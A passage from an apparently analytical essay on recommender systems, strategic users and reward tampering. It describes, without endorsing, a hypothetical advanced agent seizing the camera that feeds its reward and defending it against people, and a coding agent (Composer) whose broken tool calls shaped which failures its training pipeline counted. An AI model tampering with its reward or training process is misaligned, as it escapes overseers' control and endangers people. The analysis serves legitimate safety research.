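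Platforms have published parts of the evidence, including Google's studies of ad quality, the follow-up to the sleep reminders and Kuaishou's retention results. None of these studies compared what a learner shows when it gets credit for changing users with what it shows when it doesn't. The ethical objection to testing tampering on real people is weaker for a platform that already runs a long-horizon recommender, since it would only need to add the safer version without that credit for comparison.

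### Users who train the feed

The influence also runs the other way. Some people click, skip or ignore items in order to change what the feed will show them later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, contrast a *naive* user, who reacts to each item in the way that pays off most at that moment, with a *strategic* user, who chooses reactions to maximise total enjoyment over T items:

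U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Z is the item, B is the user's reaction to it and U is the user's enjoyment. The user's reaction to the first item affects which items come later, so the best reaction depends on how the user believes the algorithm works. With T = 1, the strategic user behaves like the naive one.

Suppose a cat video is worth 5 to someone now. They believe that watching it will fill the rest of their feed with cat videos worth 2 each, and that skipping it will bring a mixture worth 3 each. With n videos still to come, watching is worth 5 + 2n and skipping is worth 3n, so skipping is better when more than five videos remain. If they skip it, the feed records a lack of interest in a video they wanted to see.

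To test whether people do this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They excluded people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually, which left 657. Everyone had two five-minute listening sessions with songs picked at random, so nothing that a participant did could change the music. The researchers varied two things:

- They told half the participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end. They told the rest that the study was about what the general population likes.
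- Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to listening time. A third group got no such information.

Participants who had heard that likes mattered used likes and dislikes 1.9 times as often as those who had heard that listening time mattered. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure. Nearly half the participants said in a survey that they do similar things on real platforms. Some ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it, and others use private browsing or keep separate accounts for different moods.

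The 1.9-fold difference might partly reflect people trying to be helpful, though Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation. Information about how the algorithm learns should have mattered more to people who expected recommendations, since the others had little reason to care. The researchers found no significant interaction of this kind, which weakens their case somewhat. They suggest that people without the promise of recommendations may have strategised out of habit. The separate effect of the promise is therefore better evidence that people plan ahead than the 1.9-fold difference is.

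Strategic behaviour undermines the common assumption in learning from logs that a person would react to an item the same way under a new policy. Inverse-propensity weighting and YouTube's off-policy correction both rely on this assumption, although they adjust for how often the old policy showed the item. If people skip cat videos because they think the current feed over-reacts to each view, the logs understate their interest in cats for any feed that doesn't. A change in strategy can also look like a preference shift, which would complicate each of the experiments a platform might run.

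People also try to influence each other's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with or avoided content for this reason. Some join campaigns to boost creators whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. The paper models such a campaign as a game in which the recommender can learn only the stronger patterns in a table of ratings.

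Suppose nine people rate a popular book 1 and four other people rate a niche book 1. Each group forms a pattern whose strength, or singular value, is the square root of the group's size, so the strengths are 3 and 2. A recommender that misses any pattern weaker than 2.1 recommends the popular book to all 13 people. Now suppose three of the nine also rate the niche book 0.8. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 2.15, so the recommender learns it and recommends the niche book to the four who wanted it. The three still get the popular book because they rate it higher, but if they had rated the niche book above 1, the recommender would have recommended that to them instead.

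Fedorova and colleagues also simulated campaigns to promote ten niche books, using Goodreads reading records and a small language model as the recommender. In the simulation, 80 per cent of the fans of popular books each added one of the ten to their records, along with older books by one, three or seven of the ten authors. This could substantially improve recommendations for the niche readers, with very little loss of overall accuracy.

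Although the campaign is a protest, it can benefit the platform. In the example, the sum of all ratings rises from 13 to 15.4, a gain if the platform values engagement. The sum rises because users changed their behaviour in response to the recommender's failings, although its training did not aim for that response. An outer loop that selected for engagement could still favour a recommender that provokes such campaigns, but the paper does not test this.

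### Would a more advanced agent take control of its reward?

Russell's claim is about learners that change the people who supply their reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of the whole process that delivers its reward, with fatal consequences for humanity. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a magic box that shows how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

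The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. If the agent doesn't know which one to increase, it can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so it concludes that its reward depends on what the camera sees. From then on, it does best by controlling the camera and using ever more energy to protect it from people and accidents.

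In a feed, the box corresponds to how well the service suits someone, and the camera to the watch time in the log. The argument concerns agents that plan over a long period in an environment they don't fully understand, and it rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about how its environment works at least as well as a human would.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
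3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the idea that reward follows the box rather than the camera.
4. It can find out which is true at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. The agent can beat less capable opponents, such as people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

Deployed learners meet few of them:

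| Assumption | Bandit | Myopic ranker | Long-horizon recommender | Live-trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | No, it fits a fixed model of clicks | No, it predicts reactions to items | No, it estimates later engagement | Partly, since it can reason about people in words |
| 2. Rational learning | Only about which item gets clicks | No, engineers add the exploration | Mostly no, for the same reason | Not established |
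| 3. No bias towards the box | Does not arise, since the click is the goal | Does not arise, since the logged reaction is the goal | Does not arise, since logged engagement is the goal | Unclear |
| 4. Cheap experiments | Yes, on items only | It gets no credit for later benefits | Possible, but effects on people are slow and noisy | Often cheap, as one reply among millions |
| 5. Rich range of actions | No, it picks an item | No, it orders items | No, it influences people only through items | Wider, and wider still with tools |
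| 6. Beats people who resist | No | No | No | Not in the Cursor and GPT-4o cases, where the operators intervened |

Bandits come closest to the second assumption, since they give up clicks to gain information about which article people will click on. But a bandit cannot represent the question of where its clicks come from, and a myopic learner lacks the planning that the argument requires. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss myopia as a way to avoid the problem, because an agent that counts only immediate reward has little reason to run an experiment whose benefits come later.

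The third assumption hardly applies to recommenders, because engineers have already chosen which signal counts as reward. A ranker that learns to predict watch time does not separately estimate how well the feed suits the viewer, so it has no second hypothesis about its reward to test. When it favours videos that people keep watching but don't enjoy, it is doing what its reward specifies.

An agent whose weights never change after release can't use the result of its experiment in later updates, though a capable language model might still use it within a single task. Continuous updating removes that obstacle but supplies none of the listed abilities. A policy can also come to favour whatever earned reward without representing reward, as the essay *Models don't get reward* stresses. That objection is strongest for simple rankers and weaker for an agent that must work out what brings success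 in an unfamiliar task.

Evidence from feeds therefore bears on only part of the argument. If a platform found that its recommender had learned to polarise people because this increased later clicks, that would show that reward from people can train a learner to change them. It would not show that the learner had a model of where its reward came from, since trial and error could produce the same policy, as basic Q-learning did in Kasirzadeh and Evans's work. Finding no such polarisation would be equally weak evidence against Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, because their conclusion concerns agents that meet all six assumptions.

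A recommender can affect its reward only by choosing what people see. It cannot edit the log or block an update. A coding agent has more options, and Composer's broken tool calls came closer to interfering with the learning process itself, because they determined which failures the pipeline counted. Composer, too, could have learned this by trial and error, but a more capable successor could use its ability to write and run code to interfere deliberately.
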